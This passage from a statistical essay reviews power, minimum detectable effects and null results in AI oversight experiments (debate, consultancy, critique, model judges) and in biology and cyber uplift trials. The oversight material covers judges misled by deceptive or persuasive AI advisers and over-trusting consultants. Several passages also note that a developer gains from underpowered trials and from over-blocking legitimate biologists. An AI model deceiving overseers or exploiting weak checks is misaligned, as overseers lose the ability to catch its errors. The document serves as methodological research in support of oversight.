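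Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't. But a significant result for debate and a null result for consultancy don't establish a difference between the two, and the consultancy comparison could reliably detect only changes of about 20 points or more. Final accuracy differed by 9 points between the groups, with an interval from −6 to 24. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. Random switching doesn't fully explain its improvement, though, because about 35% of those who started wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who started right.

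The questions are a bigger concern. They cover only ten topics, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers, and about nine people in the debate group judged each topic. A correlation of 0.05 between people judging the same topic would raise the corrected P value to roughly 0.1. On all ten topics, the true position is that scientists have achieved something or are making progress, and the false one is that they haven't or can't. Anything that makes people more willing to believe in new technology will therefore look like better judgment, so the study also needs topics on which the sceptical position is true.

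Some of its other null results are more informative. After reading debates, 127 people discussed them in small groups, and accuracy stayed at about 62%. Only 13 people changed their answers, so the minimum detectable effect is about 8 points, before allowing for correlation within groups. Carro and colleagues did use tests that treated each group as a unit.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies a more practical setting, US courts. Its assistant checks cases against legal requirements and cites the relevant documents. It reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. These are the largest gains among several requirements, and the largest of several estimates tends to be too high. They came from requirements that involve a lot of document searching, which fits the earlier finding that quotations help.

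| Experiment | Judges and questions | Treated as random | Difference in accuracy, points | Minimum detectable effect, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 judges, about 1,470 questions | Neither | −2 to −5, arguments against quotations alone | About 4 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 13 judges | Judges | −3 and 0, arguments against none | About 7 |
| Bowman and colleagues | 4 judges per task, 100 questions per condition | Neither | +18 and +28, chat against no help | About 20 |
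| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 250 sessions | Neither; judges in a check | +10, debate against consultancy | 14 |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | 163 sessions | Neither; judges in a check | −2, debate against consultancy | 18 |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 judges, 47 questions | Not stated | +10, debate against consultancy | About 13 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 judges, 121 claims | Judges | +10, debate against consultancy | About 11 |
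| Carro and colleagues | 172 judges, one question each | Judges | +9, debate against consultancy | 21 |

Several of the minimum detectable effects depend on the assumed variances above.

In three experiments with different judges and debaters, debate beat a single adviser by about 10 points, which is fairly good evidence that it helps when the adviser is wrong half the time. The arguing itself may not be what helps, since debate also lets the judge hear both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tests this by giving a language-model judge two consultants arguing independently for opposite answers. On easy questions, accuracy was 73.5% with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with debate. On hard ones, it was 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Most of the benefit came from hearing the other side, so studies with human judges should include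 this control.

### Shared stories, debates and mistakes

Judges who read the same transcript can all be misled by the same persuasive argument. If ten judges read each of 40 debates, and judgments of the same debate have a correlation of 0.3, the 400 judgments give about as much information as 108 independent ones. Recruiting more judges to read those 40 debates would add little. AI debates are easy to generate, so researchers can give every judge a different one.

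Questions about the same story are also related, because some stories may be easier to misrepresent than others. A judge who answers several questions about one story learns its plot, so Michael and colleagues allowed each judge only one question per story.

A hypothetical study shows how much these choices matter. Twenty judges each make 20 judgments with debate and 20 with consultancy, and both conditions use the same questions. The benefit of debate has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between judges, 8 between stories and 12 between questions about one story. Transcripts on the same question differ by 15 points in how often judges answer correctly, and the residual standard deviation is 40 points.

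| Material in each condition | Minimum detectable effect, points |
|---|---|
| 10 stories, 4 questions each, one transcript per question | 16.0 |
| The same questions, a new transcript for every judgment | 13.2 |
| 40 stories, one question each, one transcript per question | 14.7 |
| 40 stories, one question each, a new transcript for every judgment | 11.7 |
| 400 stories, one question and one transcript each | 10.0 |

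All five versions have 800 judgments. In the last one, differences between judges account for about a quarter of the remaining variance, so the next improvement would be to add more judges.

Majority votes are a simple way to check whether people make the same mistakes. If four people each answer 75% of four-option questions correctly and err independently, their majority vote should be right about 92% of the time. In Bowman and colleagues' exam task, people using the model averaged 75% accuracy, but their confidence-weighted vote reached only 78%. Without the model, voting raised accuracy from 57% to 66%, about half the gain expected from independent errors. This suggests that the model gave everyone the same wrong ideas. In the reading task, however, voting added 9 points for aided judges and 1 for unaided ones. Hard questions also cause shared errors, so it would take more than four judges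 to distinguish their effect from the model's.

### When help makes people trust everything

Judges' accuracy can stay the same while they become much worse at catching mistakes. The change is visible in their sensitivity, here the share of wrong AI answers they reject, and their specificity, the share of right answers they accept.

Rahman and colleagues report enough detail to calculate both for consultancy. In the table, a judge who hasn't yet heard the consultant counts as accepting its answer if the judge's first opinion matches that answer.

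| | Before hearing the consultant | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 448 sessions | 61% | 60% |
| Specificity, 218 sessions with a correct consultant | 62% | 84% |
| Sensitivity, 230 sessions with a wrong consultant | 61% | 37% |

Judges moved towards whatever the consultant told them. The two changes almost cancel because the consultant was wrong about half the time. If it had been right 90% of the time and judges had behaved the same way, accuracy would have risen from 62% to 79%. A study reporting only accuracy would have appeared to show a 17-point improvement in oversight, even though judges missed 63% of the wrong answers instead of 39%.

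*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of oversight in a more realistic case, where judges see answers from an AI that, like real assistants, is usually but not always right. It finds that giving these judges useful help is hard. Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time scores 90%, which a careful judge may struggle to match.

Judges can also have similar overall accuracy but opposite weaknesses. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, human consultants arguing for a wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time, so sensitivity was 60%. With GPT-4 as the consultant, sensitivity was 87%, because the model was bad at lying, and specificity (the share of correct answers that judges accepted) was 74%. An overseer who had practised only on GPT-4 would be poorly prepared for a better liar.

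Critique studies carry the opposite risk, that people will see flaws where there are none. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that a model's critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) compared code reviews written by models with reviews by paid contractors, and the models caught many more of the deliberately inserted bugs. That comparison doesn't by itself measure how much a model's critiques help a person.

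Sensitivity is the share of planted flaws that reviewers catch, and an AI critic can raise it just by producing more criticisms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are flawed. Without help, reviewers catch half of the flawed answers and wrongly reject 10% of the good ones. With the critic, they catch 75% of the flawed answers but wrongly reject 40% of the good ones. They now catch about 38 flawed answers instead of 25, but false alarms rise from 95 to 380. Studies of critiques therefore need to include flawless answers as well as flawed ones to measure false alarms.

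If the AI is wrong on only a few questions, the estimate of sensitivity depends on those few, however many judges answer them. Researchers can include more wrong answers than people would meet in practice, then recalculate accuracy for a realistic mix. They shouldn't tell judges what proportion of answers are wrong unless real overseers would know it too, because people grow more suspicious when they expect more errors.

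### Language models as judges

Judgments from language models cost almost nothing. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 of them, compared with 507 from people. But running one model many times gives a precise measure of only that model's judgments. Support for a claim about AI judges in general depends on the number of different models, and models trained on similar data may amount to fewer independent judges than there are models.

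Carro and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges without giving them any prior belief. Debate changed their accuracy by +5.6 points for GPT-5.2, +3.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, −0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −1.5 for GPT-4o and −6.3 for Claude Sonnet 4. Treating the five models as a random sample of judges gives an average change of about zero, with an interval from −5.6 to 5.7 points. Even with about 1,000 judgments, the experiment doesn't show whether debate helps or harms a typical model.

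The test that gave the significant result for GPT-5.2 (P = 0.044) also counts each debate twice, once with the order of the debaters swapped. Swapping is a sensible way to cancel a preference for whoever speaks first, which Khan and colleagues also had to correct for. But the two readings of a debate aren't independent. Averaging them before the test would solve this.

Model judges also make some of the same mistakes as people. Rahman and colleagues showed GPT-4o the same debates that their human judges saw. Both were right about 70% of the time, so they would have agreed on 58% of claims if their errors were unrelated. They agreed on 68%, which implies a correlation of about 0.24 between their errors. Some of this correlation comes from hard claims, and some may come from arguments that fool both. Either way, a model's agreement with a human judge is weaker confirmation than an independent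 judge's agreement would be.

Panels of models have the same problem. Carro and colleagues gave model judges opposing prior beliefs and had them deliberate. Accuracy fell from 51% to 48% for seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but rose from 58% to 64% for panels of seven drawn from different models.

### Reanalysing the public data

Parrish et al., Michael et al., Rahman et al. and Carro et al. have released data. A reanalysis would need one row per judgment, listing the judge, question, story or topic, transcript, condition and final answer. Calculating sensitivity and specificity would also require data on which answer the AI defended and whether that answer was correct. With confidence ratings, a reanalysis could also calculate AUC.

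With these data, an analyst could fit a logistic mixed model with random intercepts for judges and questions, and let the effect of the assistance vary across both. The Obuchowski-Rockette method would also work, but it would need software that accepts incomplete data, because no judge sees every question in every condition.

For the one-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, the model needs a term for the story, since each story has about 13 questions. In Michael and colleagues' data, the same 19 people both debated and judged, so the model should also include the debaters. For Rahman and colleagues' data, the main change is to add the missing term for claims. Carro and colleagues used ten topics, which are too few to estimate how much the benefit of debate varies between topics, so the analyst should treat the topics as fixed or assume a value for that variation.

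## How often null results came from studies that were too small

The experiments in the last three sections produced at least 19 null results. For 12 of them, the 95% confidence interval includes an effect large enough to matter. For two more, the interval includes such an effect when it is measured as a ratio but not when it is measured in percentage points. The other five intervals exclude such an effect on both scales.

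How large an effect has to be to matter is a judgement, and the count depends on it. The table uses these yardsticks:

- 15 percentage points for success rates in biology and cyber tasks, which is the gain forecasters expected in Active Site's trial
- half a standard deviation (SD) of people's scores for graded work
- half a phase per person in Meta's trial, where each attack had four phases
- 10 percentage points for accuracy in oversight experiments, roughly the benefit of debate where researchers found one

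| Null result | Independent units | Minimum detectable effect | Does the interval exclude the yardstick effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, written plans, either model | 4 teams per arm | 2.4 SD | No |
| OpenAI, experts | 25 people per arm | 0.8 SD | No |
| OpenAI, students | 25 people per arm | 0.8 SD | No |
| Los Alamos, laboratory procedure | 5 people per arm | None | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, long virology task | About 15 people | 31 points | No |
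| Hong and colleagues, core sequence | 153 people | About 16 points | In points, but not as a ratio |
| Wan and colleagues, novices | 31 people | 0.52 phases | No |
| Wan and colleagues, experts | 31 people | 0.52 phases | Yes |
| Aguirre and colleagues, easiest attack, novices | About 78 people | 30 points | No |
| Aguirre and colleagues, easiest attack, technical participants | About 78 people | About 30 points | No |
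| Aguirre and colleagues, two harder attacks | 157 people | About 12 points | In points, but not as a ratio |
| Che and colleagues, effects combined across tasks | 8 tasks, 38 people | 68% chance of outperforming a person without AI | No |
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 judges | 4 points | Yes |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 13 judges | 7 points | Yes |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | 163 sessions | 18 points | No |
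| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 68 judges, 448 sessions | About 7 points | Yes |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 80 people | 20 points | No |
| Carro and colleagues, debate against consultancy | 172 people | 21 points | No |
| Carro and colleagues, group discussion | 127 people in small groups | 8 points or more | Yes |

The list covers results from comparisons between a stated control and either AI access or a method for judging AI output. It includes results that were not significant, according to either the researchers' own tests or the published figures. It leaves out comparisons between kinds of people or between models, exercises without a control arm, and the separate tasks in Active Site's trial. Many entries use the standard deviations assumed in earlier sections, and most treat the tasks as fixed. The 19 results are not independent, because they come from 13 studies.

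Nine of the 12 results on biology and cyber uplift cannot rule out the yardstick effect, compared with three of the seven on oversight. Oversight experiments rule it out more often mainly because each judgment takes minutes, so researchers can collect hundreds of them. Of all 19 results, 14 came from comparisons with less than 80% power to detect the yardstick effect, although Active Site's trial and both halves of Meta's were only just below that threshold.

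A large enough study can still produce a misleading null result if it measures the wrong thing. Rahman and colleagues' result for consultancy excludes a 10-point gain in accuracy, but it does not show that the share of wrong answers judges caught fell steeply.

The list is not a systematic review and omits unpublished studies, which could bias its share of null results in either direction. Null results may go unpublished because they are disappointing, which is the usual worry in medicine. But an AI developer has a commercial reason to publish a reassuring null result and may have a security reason to keep an alarming finding confidential.

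### Surveys of power in other fields

*The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size* (Freiman et al., 1978) made a similar count in medicine, re-examining 71 randomised trials with "negative" results. Sixty-seven of the trials had more than a 10% risk of missing a treatment that improved the response by a quarter, and 50 had more than a 10% risk of missing an improvement of a half. The survey also calculated 90% confidence intervals, which are more directly comparable with the table above. These intervals still allowed for an improvement of a quarter in 57 of the trials (80%), and an improvement of a half in 34 (48%). The figure for uplift studies, nine out of 12 (75%), falls between the two, although it is based on a different yardstick.

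Cohen had warned psychologists even earlier. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* quotes his finding that 70 studies had average power of 18% for small effects, 48% for medium ones and 83% for large ones. Whether the studies were large enough therefore depended on the size of the effect a reader cared about. The paper also simulated t-tests of an effect for which 16 observations per group gave 78% power. Power fell to 46% with eight per group and to 22% with four, the number of teams in each of RAND's arms.

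In neuroscience, Button and colleagues reported in 2013 that median power was 21%. They took the combined result of each of 49 meta-analyses as the true effect and estimated how often a typical study in that meta-analysis would have detected it. Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, reanalysed all 730 underlying studies and got a similar median of 23%. Power varied widely, with a median of 11% for studies linking particular genes to disorders and 50% for psychology.

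Nord and colleagues also found that power was extremely low in meta-analyses with null results. This is partly because they calculated power from each meta-analysis's combined effect. If that effect is close to zero, every study has power of about 5%, however many people took part. Low power may then reflect a small effect rather than small samples. The table of uplift studies avoids this problem because its yardsticks don't come from the results.

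The closest parallel is experiments in which people rate text written by language models. Card, Henderson and colleagues (*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, 2020) collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. The most common design had three raters and 100 items. They simulated this design with a mixed-effects model that let both raters and items vary. With the variation typical of most of their datasets, it had adequate power only if the two systems differed by at least a fifth of the rating scale. For 34% of the experiments, the paper didn't give the number of ratings per item, so readers can't calculate how small a difference the experiment could have detected.

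Uplift research is not unusually weak for a young field, but researchers have less time to correct its errors by repeating studies. Developers usually replace a model before anyone has repeated the trial that tested it, whereas neuroscientists can wait for other laboratories to repeat a small study.

### Power calculated from the result itself

After a null result, researchers sometimes calculate the power their study would have had if the true effect were the one they observed, then cite the low figure as a reason not to trust the result. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call the use of power calculations to interpret finished experiments "fundamentally flawed".

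Power calculated from the observed effect ("observed power") adds no information to the P value. Suppose the estimate is z standard errors from zero. In a large study, the P value depends only on z. So does observed power, which is the probability that a new estimate, drawn from a distribution centred on z, would fall more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. Each P value therefore corresponds to exactly one value of observed power.

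| P value | Power calculated from the observed effect |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 38% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.34 | 16% |
| 0.75 | 6% |

If power is calculated from the observed effect, every null result will appear to have had power of about 50% or less, even if a million people took part. This method can also rank results in the wrong order. In Meta's trial, the P values of 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts convert to power of 16% and 6%, which makes the result for experts look less informative. Both groups had 31 people, and if the gains varied equally in both, only the confidence interval for experts excludes an improvement of half a phase.

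Power calculated after a study for an effect chosen independently of its results differs from observed power. Hong and colleagues estimated 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, taking the internet arm's completion rate from the data but not the effect. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) notes earlier warnings against extending the criticism of observed power to every calculation made after data collection. Those warnings are fair, but the 36% figure still has limited use. It is the share of similar trials that would detect a doubling, whereas a reader with the data usually wants to know which effects this trial excludes. The figure is also uncertain, because five completers out of 76 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 15%.

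### Intervals, equivalence tests and Bayesian estimates

The upper end of a null result's confidence interval is the largest effect the study did not rule out. It depends on the estimate as well as on the size of the study. If the estimate is exactly zero, the upper end is 0.7 times the minimum detectable effect (1.96 standard errors divided by 2.8). If the estimate falls just short of significance, the upper end is 1.4 times the minimum detectable effect.

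Two null results from studies of similar precision can mean different things. In Aguirre and colleagues' study, novices gained 18 points on the easiest attack, and the upper end of the interval was about 39 points, above the minimum detectable effect of 30. In Michael and colleagues' experiment with AI debaters, the estimate was −2 points and the upper end of the interval was 11, below the minimum detectable effect of 18.

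Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence tests for telling a negligible effect from one that the study was too small or too noisy to detect. Researchers first choose the smallest effect they would care about, which sets a limit in each direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large and one against the hypothesis that it is at least that large in the opposite direction. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits, and the researchers can treat the effect as practically zero.

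A safety claim only has to rule out uplift above the upper limit. A model that makes people much worse at growing viruses fails a two-sided equivalence test, but that is no reason to delay its release. The developer needs only a one-sided test, which the model passes if the upper end of the 90% interval is below the upper limit.

The limit is hard to choose. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, advises researchers to specify it in advance and base it on the smallest effect of interest. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain, where researchers use 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale because patients start to say they feel slightly better at that change. Nobody can report a comparable threshold for uplift, so it has to come from a threat model, and two reasonable people may disagree about it by a factor of five. Without a limit, though, a developer has no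 basis for calling a null result reassuring.

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that an effect exceeds any chosen size, which suits a decision-maker who doesn't want a single cut-off. Hong and colleagues' model implies about a 7% chance that AI at least doubled the completion rate for the core sequence, if the uncertainty in their pooled estimate follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. Both the estimate and this probability depend on the model's assumptions.

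### What Active Site's null result rules out

Forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet arm and 27% of the AI arm would complete the core sequence, a 2.25-fold increase. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%.

The trial refutes the forecast on the difference scale but not on the ratio scale. Hong and colleagues report a risk ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecast ratio of 2.25. The difference was −1.4 points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9, which excludes the forecast difference of 15 points. They calculated the interval for the difference with Newcombe's method, which combines separate intervals for the two arms and works better than the usual formula when successes are rare.

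Both statements are correct. The forecasters were wrong about how hard the sequence is, and that mistake counts against them when uplift is measured as a difference. With four completers out of 77, the true completion rate in the AI arm is unlikely to be above about 13%, so a forecast of 27% can't be right, whatever happened in the other arm. But if only 4% of novices could complete the sequence unaided, a 2.25-fold increase would raise the rate to 9%, a five-point gain that the trial could not have distinguished from zero.

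The same choice of scale matters for the separate tasks, though not always in the same direction.

| Task | Interval for the difference, points | Interval for the risk ratio | Excludes a 15-point gain? | Excludes a 2.25-fold gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | −8.6 to 16.9 | 0.89 to 1.25 | No | Yes |
| Cell culture | −1.8 to 28.1 | 0.97 to 1.62 | No | Yes |
| Molecular cloning | −14.9 to 9.2 | 0.42 to 1.69 | Yes | Yes |
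| Virus production | −5.2 to 17.8 | 0.72 to 3.29 | No | No |
| RNA quantification | −5.6 to 13.4 | 0.57 to 4.43 | Yes | No |
| Core sequence | −9.9 to 6.9 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Yes | No |

Ruling out a 2.25-fold increase is uninformative when most people succeed unaided, because an increase that large is impossible. When hardly anyone succeeds unaided, a large percentage-point increase would be obvious, but even a large relative increase would involve only a handful of people. The trial rules out both kinds of increase only for molecular cloning, and it rules out neither for virus production.

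Whether to use the difference or the ratio depends on what the reader wants to calculate. The number of extra people who succeed is the number who try multiplied by the difference. If 1,000 people like the participants had the same eight weeks in the same laboratory, AI access would add at most about 69 completions, using the upper end of the interval. But real attackers won't have Active Site's laboratory, and their unaided chance of success may be far lower than 6.6%. An analyst who wants to know how much AI multiplies an estimate of today's risk needs the ratio, and the trial is consistent with anything from a large reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

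Hong and colleagues designed the trial to look for a benefit and did not register an equivalence test. With a 90% interval from about −8 to 5 points, the trial would have passed such a test with a limit of 10 points and narrowly failed one with a limit of 5.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues in the post for METR that the result was very informative. It surprised most of the experts and superforecasters, and several of them lowered their estimates of current risk. It also established how well novices do unaided, which people had disagreed about, so a future gain of 15 points would be easier to interpret. Both points are sound, and neither depends on the P value. The experts learned largely from the low completion rates in both arms, which would have been just as surprising if the AI arm had done slightly better.

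Calling the result "null" also leaves out some evidence of benefit. Over the length of the trial, people in the AI arm succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average (interval 1 to 11 days, P = 0.02). Hong and colleagues treat this as a measure of overall efficiency, because participants worked on several tasks at once. The result calls for some caution because it was one of several comparisons, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim that AI made no difference.

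### How much a small study can settle

Some statisticians reject the idea that a study needs 80% power to be worth running. Bacchetti (2010), in *Current Sample Size Conventions*, argues that no meaningful line separates adequate from inadequate power, that standard calculations are unreliable, and that a fixation on power distracts from estimates and confidence intervals. The first point is supported by the fact that precision improves steadily with sample size, with no jump at 80% power. Doubling a study narrows the interval by about 29% whether it starts with ten people per arm or 100.

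A small study can also be enough if only very large uplift would change a decision. If the yardsticks in the table were three times as large (45 points, 1.5 standard deviations, 1.5 phases, and 30 points of accuracy), all the null results except RAND's and Los Alamos's would rule out an effect that mattered. Someone who worries only about a model that turns complete beginners into competent virologists can take some comfort from studies with 25 people per arm. Small studies also cost less. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, although most of the cost was fixed, so doubling the number of participants would not have doubled it.

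In most research, scientists hope to find an effect, so they have a reason to avoid underpowered studies, but a developer that wants to release a model benefits from finding no uplift. If access to the model raises scores by 0.8 standard deviations, a trial with 25 people per arm would fail to detect the effect about one time in five. A trial with eight per arm would cost less and miss it about two times in three, and the developer could then truthfully report no significant uplift.

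These positions conflict less than they seem to. Bacchetti argues for reporting estimates and intervals from studies of any size. A company that did so could not use a small sample to make a model look safe, because the wide interval would show that a large effect was still possible. The abuse is reporting only that a difference was not significant. A small study is a reasonable way to look for alarming effects and to learn how people use a model. But a null result should count as grounds for release only if its interval excludes the smallest effect that would have led the developer to add safeguards. Most of the uplift studies in the table don't meet that standard.

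Small studies are more useful when others can combine them. If ten trials with ten people per arm used comparable tasks and controls and published their averages and standard deviations, together they could give about the same precision as one trial with 100 per arm. Small studies rarely meet these conditions at present.

### Significant results from small studies

Low power also makes significant estimates too large on average, because only a large estimate can reach significance in a small study. Card and colleagues illustrate this with a population in which 65% of people prefer one system to another. A study of 100 people detects the preference more than 80% of the time, and its significant results only slightly overestimate it. A study of 25 people detects it about 30% of the time. At least 18 of the 25 must prefer that system for the result to be significant, so every significant estimate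 in that direction is at least 72%.

The exaggeration is worse at the sample sizes common in uplift research. With ten people per arm, an estimate has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.5, fewer than one study in five will detect it, and the estimates from those studies will average about 1.2, more than twice the true effect. A small study will occasionally find a significant effect in the wrong direction.

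A significant result from a small study is also less likely to be correct, as *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging* points out. Suppose researchers test 100 models, of which 20 provide uplift. With 80% power, they detect 16 of the 20 and get about four false positives from the other 80, so four in five significant results are correct. With 20% power, they detect only four of the 20 but still get about four false positives, so half of the significant results are correct.

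This exaggeration affects some of the positive findings in earlier sections more than others. In Anthropic's chemistry trial, with groups of seven and three, an ordinary t-test would be significant only for a difference of at least 1.6 standard deviations, so a modest estimate could hardly have been reported as "significant uplift". In the April biology trial, with groups of 12 and six, the threshold was about 0.16 on the scoring scale if individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15. The observed gain of 0.27 is well above that, so any exaggeration is probably smaller than in the chemistry trial.

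Overestimating a danger is usually a less serious mistake than missing one, but it can lead a developer to block legitimate biologists. If the next model's trial is larger and gives a more accurate, smaller estimate, the newer model will also look safer than the old one.

### What to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* addresses the problem briefly, in an appendix of provisional advice on uplift studies drawn from interviews with people who have run them. Its 28 formal criteria cover only benchmarks, which test a model without human participants. The appendix says that cost may force researchers to use small samples and that such studies can still be valuable. It advises that reports of these studies state plainly which effects the study was large enough to detect and which it was not, and that they not overstate their conclusions.

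That advice is sound, but a company could satisfy it by saying only that its sample was small. Two of the standard's criteria for benchmarks would be more demanding if developers applied them to uplift studies. Developers would have to state in advance which results would rule a capability in or out, and say what evidence would have changed their conclusion. The standard's sample text for the second criterion lists an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices as one of five possible grounds for raising a model's risk level. A threshold like that is easy to check against an interval. Developers also need to state the scale, because at Active Site's unaided completion rate, a gain of 30 percentage points would be more than a fivefold increase.

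A reader can judge a null result, or a significant one, if the report gives:

- the smallest effect that would have changed the decision, in points or as a ratio, with the date on which the researchers fixed it
- the number of independent people or teams in each arm, the number of tasks, and whether the conclusion extends to new tasks
- the number of successes in each arm, or the average score and its standard deviation
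- 95% intervals for both the difference and the ratio, calculated in a way that allows for correlated results
- whether the upper end of the 90% interval is below the limit
- the minimum detectable effect from the original plan, and what it becomes with the control arm's actual success rate
- every outcome the researchers tested, including those they added or changed after registering the study
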